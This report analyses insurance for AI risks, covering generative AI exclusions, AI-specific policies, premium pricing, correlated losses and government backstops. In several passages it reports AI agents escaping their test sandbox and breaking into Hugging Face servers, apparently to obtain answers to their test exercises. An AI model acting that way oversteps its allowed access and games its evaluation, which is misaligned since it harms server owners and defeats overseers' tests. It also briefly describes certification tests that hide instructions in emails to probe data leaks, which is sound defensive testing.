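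AIG's explanation that it filed the form as a precaution is believable. Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), meaning that an insurer may use it only for its riskiest customers, or never. The filing still matters to those customers, because AIG can add the form at any renewal once a state has approved it.

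### The standard exclusions

Most insurers start from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to an estimate cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In July 2025 ISO published three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, for use from January 2026.

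| Form | What it removes |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products sold and work completed |

All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A system that can do this meets the definition regardless of what it did in the incident.

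These forms would change little for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because standard general liability policies already exclude damage to electronic data. They would matter much more if an agent shut down a factory's cooling system and started a fire, or falsely accused someone of murder. CG 40 47 would remove cover for both, while CG 40 48 would remove it only for the false accusation.

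Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal (2026) that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails is probably better off with an AI exclusion than with no liability insurance. This argument for exclusions is much weaker for a company whose main business is AI.

According to CSIS, ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026, that it was drafting more exclusions, this time for agentic AI. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

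### W. R. Berkley's broader wording

Berkley's exclusion, which it calls "absolute", applies to directors' and officers' insurance, errors and omissions insurance, and fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage employee benefit plans. An AI company or its chief executive would most likely turn to these policies if a customer or shareholder sued.

Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion applies to the use or development of AI, a company's own AI policies and procedures, and any breach of a legal duty in using AI. The wording in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* also applies to claims about a company's plans or capabilities involving AI, violations of AI laws, and demands by "any person or entity" that the company investigate, monitor or contain AI's risks.

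If OpenAI had this exclusion in its directors' policy, the policy would cover almost no claims about rogue agents. It would not cover a shareholder lawsuit over poor oversight of agents. Nor would it cover a claim that Sam Altman had misled investors about them, which is one of the more likely routes to personal liability. The exclusion's last item might even stop the policy from paying for a lawyer to help an executive answer the Federal Trade Commission. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has accepted such a clause, and it is hard to see why either would buy a policy with it.

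The duty to defend depends on the plaintiff's allegations, which normally helps policyholders. But Berkley's wording also excludes "alleged" uses of AI, so if a plaintiff wrongly claims that an AI system made a decision, the insurer could refuse to pay for the lawyers who would prove that a person made it.

### Would a break-in "arise out of" generative AI?

ISO's generative AI exclusion would probably apply if an agent broke into a server by writing and running code. Such an agent is a generative AI system under ISO's definition, and the break-in would not have happened without it. California's courts require only a slight causal link for one thing to "arise out of" another, and they have read the phrase this way in exclusions as well as in promises to pay.

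The developer could answer that the real cause was ordinary carelessness by its staff, who isolated the test badly and missed warnings, and that no policy excludes such carelessness. The best precedent for this argument is *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), in which a man who had filed down the trigger of his pistol drove off the road while hunting rabbits from his car. The gun went off and injured a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries "arising out of" the use of a vehicle, but California's Supreme Court made the insurer pay, because filing the trigger was careless whether or not he was driving.

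A badly isolated sandbox is different because it harms nobody until an agent escapes from it, so a court would probably apply the exclusion. The developer would have a better case for cover if the same weakness had also let in human criminals, at least for the damage the criminals did.

The exclusion could also apply to companies that barely use AI. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, he says in Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, the exclusion could apply. The broker Gallagher likewise warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even if AI is only one of several causes.

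The limits of generative AI are less clear. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a camera system on a production line that wrongly passes thousands of defective parts. The system doesn't write or draw anything, but an insurer could argue that a "pass" result is a "response". The policyholder would reply that this reading makes "generative" meaningless, and courts usually resolve such doubts against the insurer.

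Insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that no court had given a leading ruling on these exclusions as of July. She expects the first legal battles to be over errors and omissions policies and directors' policies. Policyholders may also argue that an exclusion makes their cover illusory because it removes nearly everything the policy promised. A company that sells only AI agents could argue this well if its errors and omissions policy contained an absolute exclusion, although it would have to explain why it bought the policy.

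### When a supplier used the AI

ISO's forms don't specify who must have used the AI for an exclusion to apply. Suppose a hospital hires a maintenance company, whose AI agent switches off the ventilation and makes patients ill. If the patients sue the hospital, its general liability insurer could refuse to pay under CG 40 47, even though the hospital never used AI. Insuraviews, a company that analyzes insurance filings, warns that the definitions in these exclusions don't distinguish a company's own AI tools from those of outside suppliers, according to Big I.

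Insurers can write narrower exclusions. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one from a policy that applies to the use of generative AI "by the 'insured'". That limit would probably preserve the hospital's cover. But the same clause excludes claims "in any way involving" such use, so the insurer might still dispute the claim if the hospital had sent the maintenance company a single AI-written email. Haynes Boone's main advice is that these clauses are negotiable.

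Berkley's exclusion is harsher on this point too. It expressly applies when a company fails to notice that content came from someone else's AI, so a business that paid a forged invoice or published a supplier's fake photograph could lose cover for any resulting lawsuit.

A company without cover may not be able to recover the money from the model's developer either. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. If the maintenance company had paid OpenAI $60,000 in that period and owed the hospital $3 million, it could recover at most 2% of its loss. Developers promise to cover some copyright claims against their customers, but not claims for injuries or cyberattacks.

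### Where the 80% figure comes from

CSIS and PYMNTS both report that regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, but they count as one source because both took the figure from The Information's April 2026 article *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. PYMNTS says the requests came from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. CSIS first attributes the requests to subsidiaries of large insurers, but later applies the percentage to insurers in general. Neither says how many requests there were.

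Insuraviews got a very different number when it examined more than 40,000 insurance forms of all kinds filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. It found that regulators had approved just over 41% of the generative AI exclusions and rejected less than 1%.

Both figures can be right. Most of the filings Insuraviews studied were only weeks old, so regulators had presumably not yet decided on the rest. If they had approved 41 of every 100 requests and rejected one, they approved about 98% of those they decided. The Information may also have looked at older filings by a few very large companies.

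Approval also doesn't necessarily mean that the regulator endorsed a form, because in many states an insurer can treat it as approved if the regulator doesn't object within a set time. According to Insuraviews, the few exclusions that regulators rejected were too broad, lacked a proper definition of generative AI, took away the duty to defend or conflicted with new state laws on AI.

In the most recent count, Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia by July 31, of which 2,369 (58%) were in force. An insurer that files one form everywhere creates about 50 records, so the total could represent as few as 82 forms. A form in force may be in any number of policies, including none. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, therefore goes further than the evidence,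 because the article counts filings rather than policies.

The safest conclusion is that regulators have rarely blocked AI exclusions. Nobody has published the share of businesses that have lost cover, and even Lam did not know how many insurers were using the forms he helped write. These counts also leave out insurers in the surplus lines market, which generally don't need a state's approval for their wording. That market specializes in unusual risks, so the approval rates may have little bearing on OpenAI or Anthropic.

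Views on how far exclusions have spread depend partly on the speaker. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies evidence to underwriters, thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that there had been very few claims. Doyle's colleague Nick Studer added that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). McMullin expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of refusing them, so competition may also limit exclusions.

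### Policies that cover AI by name

Companies could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, but Rosanes reports that small contractors have no comparable replacement for lost AI cover, at least from insurers whose forms need state approval. Larger companies have more choice. PYMNTS lists products from Munich Re and several startups, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

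The products differ most in their trigger, which is the event that makes the policy pay.

| Seller | Trigger | Highest reported limit | Exclusions and gaps | Main buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Harm from an agent's failure, such as leaked data or a faulty action | $50 million | Risky systems, until the company fixes them | Companies that sell or use agents |
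| Armilla | Poor performance, false output or breaking regulations | $25 million | Medical diagnosis and mental health | Companies whose models pass its tests |
| Testudo | A legal claim over generative AI during the policy period | Not reported | Losses that lead to no claim | Medium and large companies that use generative AI |
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed level | Not reported | Losses without a measured fall in performance | Companies that build or use AI models |
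| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights or breaches of the EU AI Act | Not reported | Companies that only use outside services such as ChatGPT | Companies with their own generative models |

Munich Re, a German reinsurer that also insures companies directly, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer and pays if the AI misses it, without anyone having to sue or prove that someone was careless. Suppose a lender's AI checks 100,000 loan applications a year, Munich Re guarantees an error rate of at most 5%, and each error costs $40. If the actual rate is 9%, there are 4,000 more errors than promised, and a policy that covers all of them would pay $160,000.

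This trigger is a poor fit for rogue agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were very capable, and most already had the right answers to their test exercises. A policy that paid only for a high error rate would have paid nothing for the damage they caused.

Testudo's policy covers lawsuits, so it could help a company sued by the owner of a hacked server, but it would not pay a company that only had to investigate its own agent. AIUC's cover fits best because it lists an agent's misuse of tools among the failures it covers. But even its highest limit of $50 million would be small for a frontier developer, and AIUC designed its certification for products that companies sell to businesses, not for laboratory experiments.

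Large insurers have also added AI clauses to their ordinary policies, and these can cover less than customers expect. Tom's Hardware reports that a QBE clause covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's limit, which would be $250,000 on a $10 million policy. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents, but not "widespread" ones that could affect many customers at once. If one developer's agents entered 100 servers, a customer who owned one of them might have to argue about whether the incident was widespread. In June 2026 the British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines, according to CSIS.

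Forecasts for the market differ so widely that they are of little use. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. An AFP article in The Star, *Who covers AI business blunders?*, cites Deloitte's projection of up to $4.8 billion in AI insurance premiums worldwide by 2032. Kvist's figure is about a hundred times larger, and he was raising money when he gave it.

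### How AIUC-1 feeds into an insurance decision

AIUC uses AIUC-1, its own safety standard for AI agents, to decide whether to insure an AI system, for how much, and on what conditions. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

A company that wants the certificate first compares its agent with the standard's requirements. AIUC then runs thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, according to the audit firm Schellman, which collects independent evidence for the process. A tester might hide an instruction in a customer's email and see whether the agent obeys it and sends out private data. Another auditor, BSI, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it checks the company's policies, processes and operational controls.

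The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests at least every quarter. According to a promotional profile, *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, companies whose systems test as safer get better insurance terms, while those with riskier systems have to fix the problems before they can get cover.

Other insurers use less evidence or different evidence. Armilla tests a customer's model for weaknesses and compares the customer's risk management with international standards. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour, based on general facts such as which company's model a customer uses and for what. Testudo also scans American court filings to see which uses of AI lead to lawsuits. The filings give it data on legal claims, but little information about whether a particular customer has given its agent too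 many passwords.

Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an industry member as saying that AI controls were not yet a standard or decisive factor for ordinary insurers. Some insurers had begun to ask for human review of AI-written messages and for logs of AI output. After the Hugging Face break-in, Browne Jacobson suggested that insurers also ask what stops an agent from reaching systems outside its task. Companies with poor answers might face exclusions or much higher premiums.

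### Does an audit predict losses?

Nobody has published evidence that agents with an AIUC-1 certificate cause fewer insurance claims than agents without one. The tests make sense, since an agent that leaks data in a simulation may well do so at work. But to set prices, insurers need to know how much certification reduces claims, if at all, and they can only learn that from claims data.

Insurers will need time to collect enough data to tell whether certification reduces claims. Suppose that 2% of companies with uncertified agents make a claim each year, and that certification halves this to 1%. By the standard sample-size formula, an insurer would need about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified customers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. With 200 of each, it would expect two claims from the certified group and four from the uncertified group, a difference that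 could easily be due to chance. If developers replace their models every few months, the audited agents may be out of use before the insurer knows how well the audit worked.

Even a large difference in claims between certified and uncertified companies might not show that certification reduces losses, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate and might have had fewer losses anyway. An insurer could separate the effect of certification from that of carefulness by comparing each company's claims before and after certification, but young companies have little history to compare.

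AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It earns more business if more agents pass, though lax testing will cost it money if it shares in the losses on its policies. Kvist compares AIUC to the independent bodies that crash-test cars, observing that Toyota doesn't test its own. The comparison would be closer if a separate organization ran the technical tests. Schellman and BSI do some outside checking, mostly of a company's records and controls.

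The older evidence that cyber insurers rely on may not work well for AI risks either. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She sells an alternative, so she has an interest in this finding, and it doesn't show that AI controls would have done better. But it does fit the known cases. A second login check wouldn't have stopped an agent whose owner had already given it a valid password.

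### Would insurance make agents safer?

Optimists argue that because insurers lose money when agents cause harm, they will demand better controls and charge careless companies more. Kvist says that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and regards it as an alternative to both government rules and voluntary promises by AI companies. As historical support, CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the association that drafts many American fire codes, and that car insurers funded an institute, set up in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have shaped vehicle design for decades.

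The pessimistic argument rests on a more recent example, cyber insurance. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarizes, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that it mostly failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

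Both can be true, because the result depends on what the insurer can verify. Suppose a company's agents have a 10% chance each year of causing a $4 million loss, and a monitoring system that costs $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The system is worth buying because it cuts the average annual loss by $200,000. If the insurer can verify the system, it should be willing to lower the premium by about that much, so the company buys it. Otherwise the insurer has no reason to lower the premium, and the company saves $100,000 by going without the system.

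In the second case, insurance makes the agents less safe than no insurance would, because a rich company that had to pay the $4 million itself would buy the system. An exclusion can therefore make large companies more careful, but it does less for small ones. For a startup with only $500,000 to lose, the system would reduce the average loss by $25,000, so the startup wouldn't spend $100,000 on it. If its agents then caused harm, the victims would go mostly unpaid.

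The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data", and that insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. CSIS concludes that insurance is regulating AI "by withdrawal", but one table it reproduces is weaker evidence than it looks. The table compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. Many of those gaps exist because each kind of policy has always covered only certain losses, just as car insurance has never covered patent lawsuits.

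More data would help, whichever side is right. CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents, and Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report incidents in a standard form. A startup called Harbor plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The monitoring would give Harbor much better information than a yearly questionnaire, but it would require access to almost everything its customers' agents do.

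Insurers will probably have the most influence over companies that sell agents to other businesses, which may need a certificate or proof of insurance to win customers. They have much less influence over the developers whose agents escaped in 2026. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 and was worth over $850 billion in June 2026, so it could lose all of that cover and still keep testing.

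## How insurers price the risk, and what is too large to insure

The premium for insuring AI agents has to pay for the expected loss (the average cost of claims), the insurer's expenses, the capital it holds for bad years, and the chance that its estimates are wrong. Agents complicate all of these except the expenses. Some possible losses are so large that insurers may not sell enough cover at any price.

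### Building a premium

Suppose a parcel company lets an AI agent pay suppliers and answer customers. Its insurer might start with three things that could go wrong. The figures are invented for this example.

| What goes wrong | Chance per year | Cost | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pays a fake invoice | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| A hidden instruction in an email makes it leak customers' data | 1% | $3 million | $30,000 |
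| The AI model fails and deliveries stop | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |

The expected loss is $50,000 a year. The insurer might add $15,000 in case its estimates are too low. If it holds $100,000 of capital for this policy and its investors want a 10% return, that adds another $10,000, for a subtotal of $75,000. If staff, commissions and other expenses take a quarter of the premium, the premium is $100,000.

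Many insurers do not make this calculation. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to CSIS.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Insurers have few past claims to learn from. If an insurer has 300 customers with AI agents and none makes a claim in a year, it can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of a claim is below about 1%. The true chance could be 1% or 0.05%, and the right price at 1% would be twenty times as high as at 0.05%. Under a traditional actuarial rule, an insurer needs 1,082 claims before it relies entirely on its own data. At one claim per 100 customers a year, collecting that many would take one year with about 108,000 customers, or ten years with 10,800.

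The insurer Allianz Commercial warned in November that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) recommends that insurers record an AI-specific cause for each claim from the start.

The size of a typical loss is also unclear. CSIS lists an Air Canada chatbot error that cost 812 Canadian dollars, the $25 million deepfake fraud at Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all four to AI systems that confidently generate false content, but at least two had other causes. Criminals made the Arup deepfakes on purpose, and the copyright case was about how Anthropic obtained books. An insurer that priced these risks separately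 would face a narrower range of losses for each, but would have even fewer cases on which to base its prices.

Past claims also go out of date quickly. Developers replace their models every few months, so a year of claims may come from a model that nobody uses any more. CSIS cites figures from the AI insurer Testudo showing that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 137% in 2024–25. If claims grew at that rate, a premium based on the previous year's claims would raise only 42% of the money needed. Cyber insurers have a similar problem. According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which CSIS also cites, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A premium that assumes customers have a few weeks to install a fix would now be much too low.

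Developers restrict access to some of their most capable models, so underwriters cannot test them. Gallagher Re concluded that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The law adds to the uncertainty. Kalinich (2025), the Aon executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that agents make it unclear whether the developer, the company using the agent or the person who set its limits is responsible. An insurer may be able to estimate how often agents cause harm and still not know which of its customers will have to pay.

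### Two studies of how to insure AI

Zhu, an engineer at New York University, reviews public policy wordings and earlier research on cyber insurance, and proposes that insurers build a price from five kinds of evidence:

- what the agent does and what it has permission to change
- how well the customer controls it
- a library of possible accidents and attacks
- the cost of similar claims under older types of policy
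- which AI models, cloud services and other suppliers the customer shares with others

The table for the parcel company shows the third and fourth steps on a small scale. The second step would change its numbers. For example, if a person had to approve every large payment, the insurer might lower its estimate of the chance of paying a fake invoice from 5% to 1%, which would reduce the expected loss by $8,000.

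Zhu's most useful proposal is to base the price on the agent's permissions instead of the customer's revenue. Two companies of the same size can use the same model, one to draft letters and the other to move money, and the second is a far greater risk. Customers would have to tell the insurer when they gave an agent more autonomy or removed an approval step. This would alert the insurer to a common way that risk increases, though a strict version of the clause could leave a company uninsured because an employee changed a setting. The paper shows what insurers should ask about, but it contains no claims data or calculated premiums to help them decide how much to charge.

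The Geneva Association, a research group funded by insurers, also studied demand. For *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Their answers did not commit them to buying it, and even if they meant what they said, 10% may not be enough. For a company that spends $100,000 a year on insurance, 10% is $10,000. That equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and leaves nothing for the insurer's expenses or capital.

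Companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already had serious failures, were the most interested in insurance. This points to adverse selection, where the customers most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss and the other half have a 5% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each at least $30,000 to cover its expected losses. The careful companies, whose expected loss is only $10,000, may decide not to buy. The insurer then has to charge the rest at least $50,000.

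Jia and colleagues also applied nine tests of insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Generative AI did worst on three of them: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the difference between what the customer knows and what the insurer can check. The researchers recommend that insurers start with small trial policies and learn from the claims, as cyber insurers did. Their survey predates the escapes of 2026 and covers generative AI in general, so it contains little about rogue agents.

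Under a law the governor signed in June 2026, Connecticut may license up to five organizations to verify AI systems, in a pilot that starts in July 2027. A CSIS paper recommends this model, but Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the model, sponsored the paper. Verification could help an insurer separate careful companies from careless ones, but it would do much less about losses that hit both at once.

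### How linked losses add up

How badly accumulation (many losses from one cause) affects an insurer depends on three numbers. N is the number of policies, p is the chance that each has a claim in a given year, and r is the correlation between any two policies. If r is 0, the policies are independent, and if it is 1, they always claim together. The average number of claims is N × p. The variance, which measures how widely the number of claims spreads around that average, is

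N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The part before the brackets is the variance of N independent policies. The part in brackets accounts for the link between each policy and the N − 1 others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which roughly measures how far a typical year is from the average.

An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, should expect 100 claims a year, or $100 million, whatever the correlation between claims. If the claims are independent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10 claims, or $10 million. If the correlation r is 0.1, the variance is about 1,001 times as large, or about 99,000, and the standard deviation is about 315 claims, or $315 million.

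With a correlation of 0.1, when one customer has a claim, the chance that any other customer has one rises from 1% to 10.9%. The table also shows the amount that the insurer's losses would exceed about once in 200 years, a common standard for how much capital an insurer needs. That column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for linked events.

| Correlation (r) | Chance of a claim if another customer has one | Standard deviation | 1-in-200-year loss |
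| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | $10 million | $127 million |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | $33 million | about $200 million |
| 0.01 | 2% | $100 million | about $530 million |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | $315 million | about $2.1 billion |

Correlation between claims has a large effect on the premium. If claims are independent, the insurer needs about $27 million of capital on top of its expected losses, or $2,700 per policy. At a 10% return, that adds $270 a year to each premium. If r is 0.1, the insurer needs about $2 billion, or $200,000 per policy, which adds $20,000 a year. The expected loss on each policy is only $10,000, so most of the premium would pay for capital that the insurer almost never uses.

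Selling more policies doesn't reduce the risk much when claims are correlated. If claims are independent, an insurer that grows from 10,000 to a million policies cuts its standard deviation from 10% of its expected losses to 1%. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 315% of expected losses. Lowering the limit to $250,000 per claim would cut the insurer's 1-in-200-year loss to about $525 million, which may be one reason insurers offer so little AI cover to each customer.

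Years without claims can also mislead an insurer. In the same model, with r at 0.1, about half of all years have no claims. An insurer could easily go two or three years without a claim, decide that it had overcharged, and cut its prices before the first bad year.

Uncertainty about the right price increases an insurer's risk much as correlation between claims does. Suppose claims are otherwise independent, but the insurer doesn't know whether every customer's chance of a claim is 0.5% or 1.5%. If both are equally likely, the standard deviation of total claims rises from $10 million to about $51 million, because an insurer that has underpriced one policy has underpriced all of them.

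Nobody has published a reliable value of r for AI agents. The best recent comparison is probably the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that amount. Insurers coped easily, partly because many cyber policies have waiting periods. Waiting periods would not protect insurers if a rogue agent stole data.

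Insurers may not be able to lower the correlation enough by choosing customers that use different AI providers. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) describes research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, which warns that losses can spread even when the providers differ. Zhu's list of shared suppliers shows how this could happen, since two rival models may run on the same cloud service or reach customers' data through the same software connector.

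### One large loss or 10,000 linked ones

These calculations help explain Kalinich's remark in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that became "1,000 or 10,000 losses", as CSIS quotes him. AI News' *AI is too risky to insure* (2025) gives only the figure of 10,000.

A $400 million loss at one company is painful for insurers but limited. Perhaps 20 insurers share the cover, each with at most $20 million at stake, and each knew that figure when it signed the policy. If an AI model fails and 10,000 companies each lose $1 million, the total is $10 billion, or 25 times as much. No single limit caps that total, and an insurer may not know how many of its customers use the model.

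However, the number of claims matters less than the remark implies. If 10,000 companies each lost $40,000, the total would again be $400 million, and many of the losses would fall below the companies' retentions. Insurers have more reason to fear linked claims that are also large. In November 2026, Aon repeated its warning about systemic losses from failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Aon has a commercial interest in such warnings because it sells advice on these risks, but the arithmetic above holds regardless.

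The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's July 2026 study, which Kalinich co-wrote, describes a severe AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses, and trillions in wider costs if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses used less AI. Rosanes stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Munich Re put worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion in 2024, so $100 billion would be more than six years of premiums. But Hurricane Katrina cost insurers roughly $100 billion in today's money, and the industry survived. Only part of the losses in the AI scenario would be insured, so the greater danger may be to companies without cover.

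### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described the same limit in its October share-offering filing, warning that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic also doubted that any single insurer, or potentially even the whole industry, would have "sufficient capacity" for a catastrophe. Anthropic presented such an incident as a possibility, not as something that had happened, according to EconoTimes.

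Such warnings also help protect Anthropic if investors sue. Federal law gives companies a "safe harbor" for predictions that come with proper warnings. The safe harbor doesn't cover a company's first public offering, but courts have long applied a similar rule there. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warning even if they thought a catastrophe very unlikely, so it is weak evidence of how likely one is. The warning is better evidence of a shortage of insurance, because brokers independently describe the same shortage.

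The protection works only against claims by investors. The State of AI, a news site, observes that these rules assume the worst outcome is a financial loss. Victims of an Anthropic model could use the warning against the company. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, predicts that the warning will appear in litigation.

Sellers found two more relevant disclosures in the filing. One is of Anthropic's uncapped indemnities, which probably concern copyright if they are promises to customers. Losses from such promises can accumulate as they do from insurance policies. If publishers sued 1,000 of Anthropic's customers over text from the same model, Anthropic could owe money to all of them at once, without having collected a premium for the risk.

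The other disclosure is that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. CSIS says Anthropic paid from its own balance sheet, while Sellers's wording leaves open whether insurers paid part of the settlement. The case did not involve agents, but it shows how one decision inside a developer can create hundreds of thousands of small liabilities.

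### What developers can pay themselves

Anthropic could afford the settlement, which was a little over 1% of the $131 billion it had before going public. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Much of the cash will therefore go to suppliers, and less may be left for a victim who sues in five years.

OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million, which Aon arranged, is also small next to what the company may owe. According to CSIS, Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help the open-source community defend itself. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. The request equals a third of the reported maximum, but an insurer might well refuse to pay for it, since the computing power would be a gift to the community and not compensation for a proven loss.

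Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. Suppose a developer put $500 million into a captive, which then bought another $500 million of cover from reinsurers. If the developer's agents caused $3 billion of damage, the captive would pay $1 billion and the developer would owe the other $2 billion. Including the money it put into the captive, the developer would bear $2.5 billion of the loss, and the reinsurers would bear $500 million.

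A captive still sets money aside before an incident, gives the developer access to reinsurers, and produces claims records that might help to price later policies. It does not help the thousands of businesses that use the developer's models. A small developer cannot copy the idea because it does not have $500 million to set aside. No developer has announced a captive for rogue agents.

### Should governments cover the largest losses?

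Governments have stepped in before when insurers would not cover a risk alone. After IRA bombings in London, Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 to reinsure terrorism losses. Insurers pay premiums into the pool, and the government guarantees it. The United States created a program through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That program can cover cyberattacks, but only if the Treasury certifies them as terrorism, so it would not cover losses from an AI agent that broke into a company to find test answers.

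CSIS prefers the model of the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Each American nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would decide how to compensate victims for any damage beyond it.

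The July study sketches a version for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. With a $20 billion fund, a $30 billion catastrophe would cost private insurers $500 million, the AI industry $20 billion and the government $9.5 billion.

The first difficulty is that the United States has about 95 reactors but only a few leading AI developers. If five developers shared the $20 billion, each would owe $4 billion, even if only one of them had caused the accident. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably pay, but a smaller competitor might go bankrupt. The arrangement would at least give developers a strong reason to monitor one another's safety, and perhaps to keep newcomers out.

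CSIS also acknowledges that an AI accident would be harder to identify than a nuclear one. Reactors stand in known places under one regulator, so it is clear when and where an accident has happened. A fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator, and they might disagree about whether it was one event. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance what kind of failure counts, how large the losses must be and who decides. Without those definitions, insurers and the government could spend years in court while victims wait for compensation.

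Government cover can also make accidents more likely, because people take less care when someone else bears the loss. A developer that pays nothing for damage above $20 billion, for example, has less reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster. Insurers call this moral hazard. The July study favors government involvement, but it warns that the American terrorism program works as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence of moral hazard.

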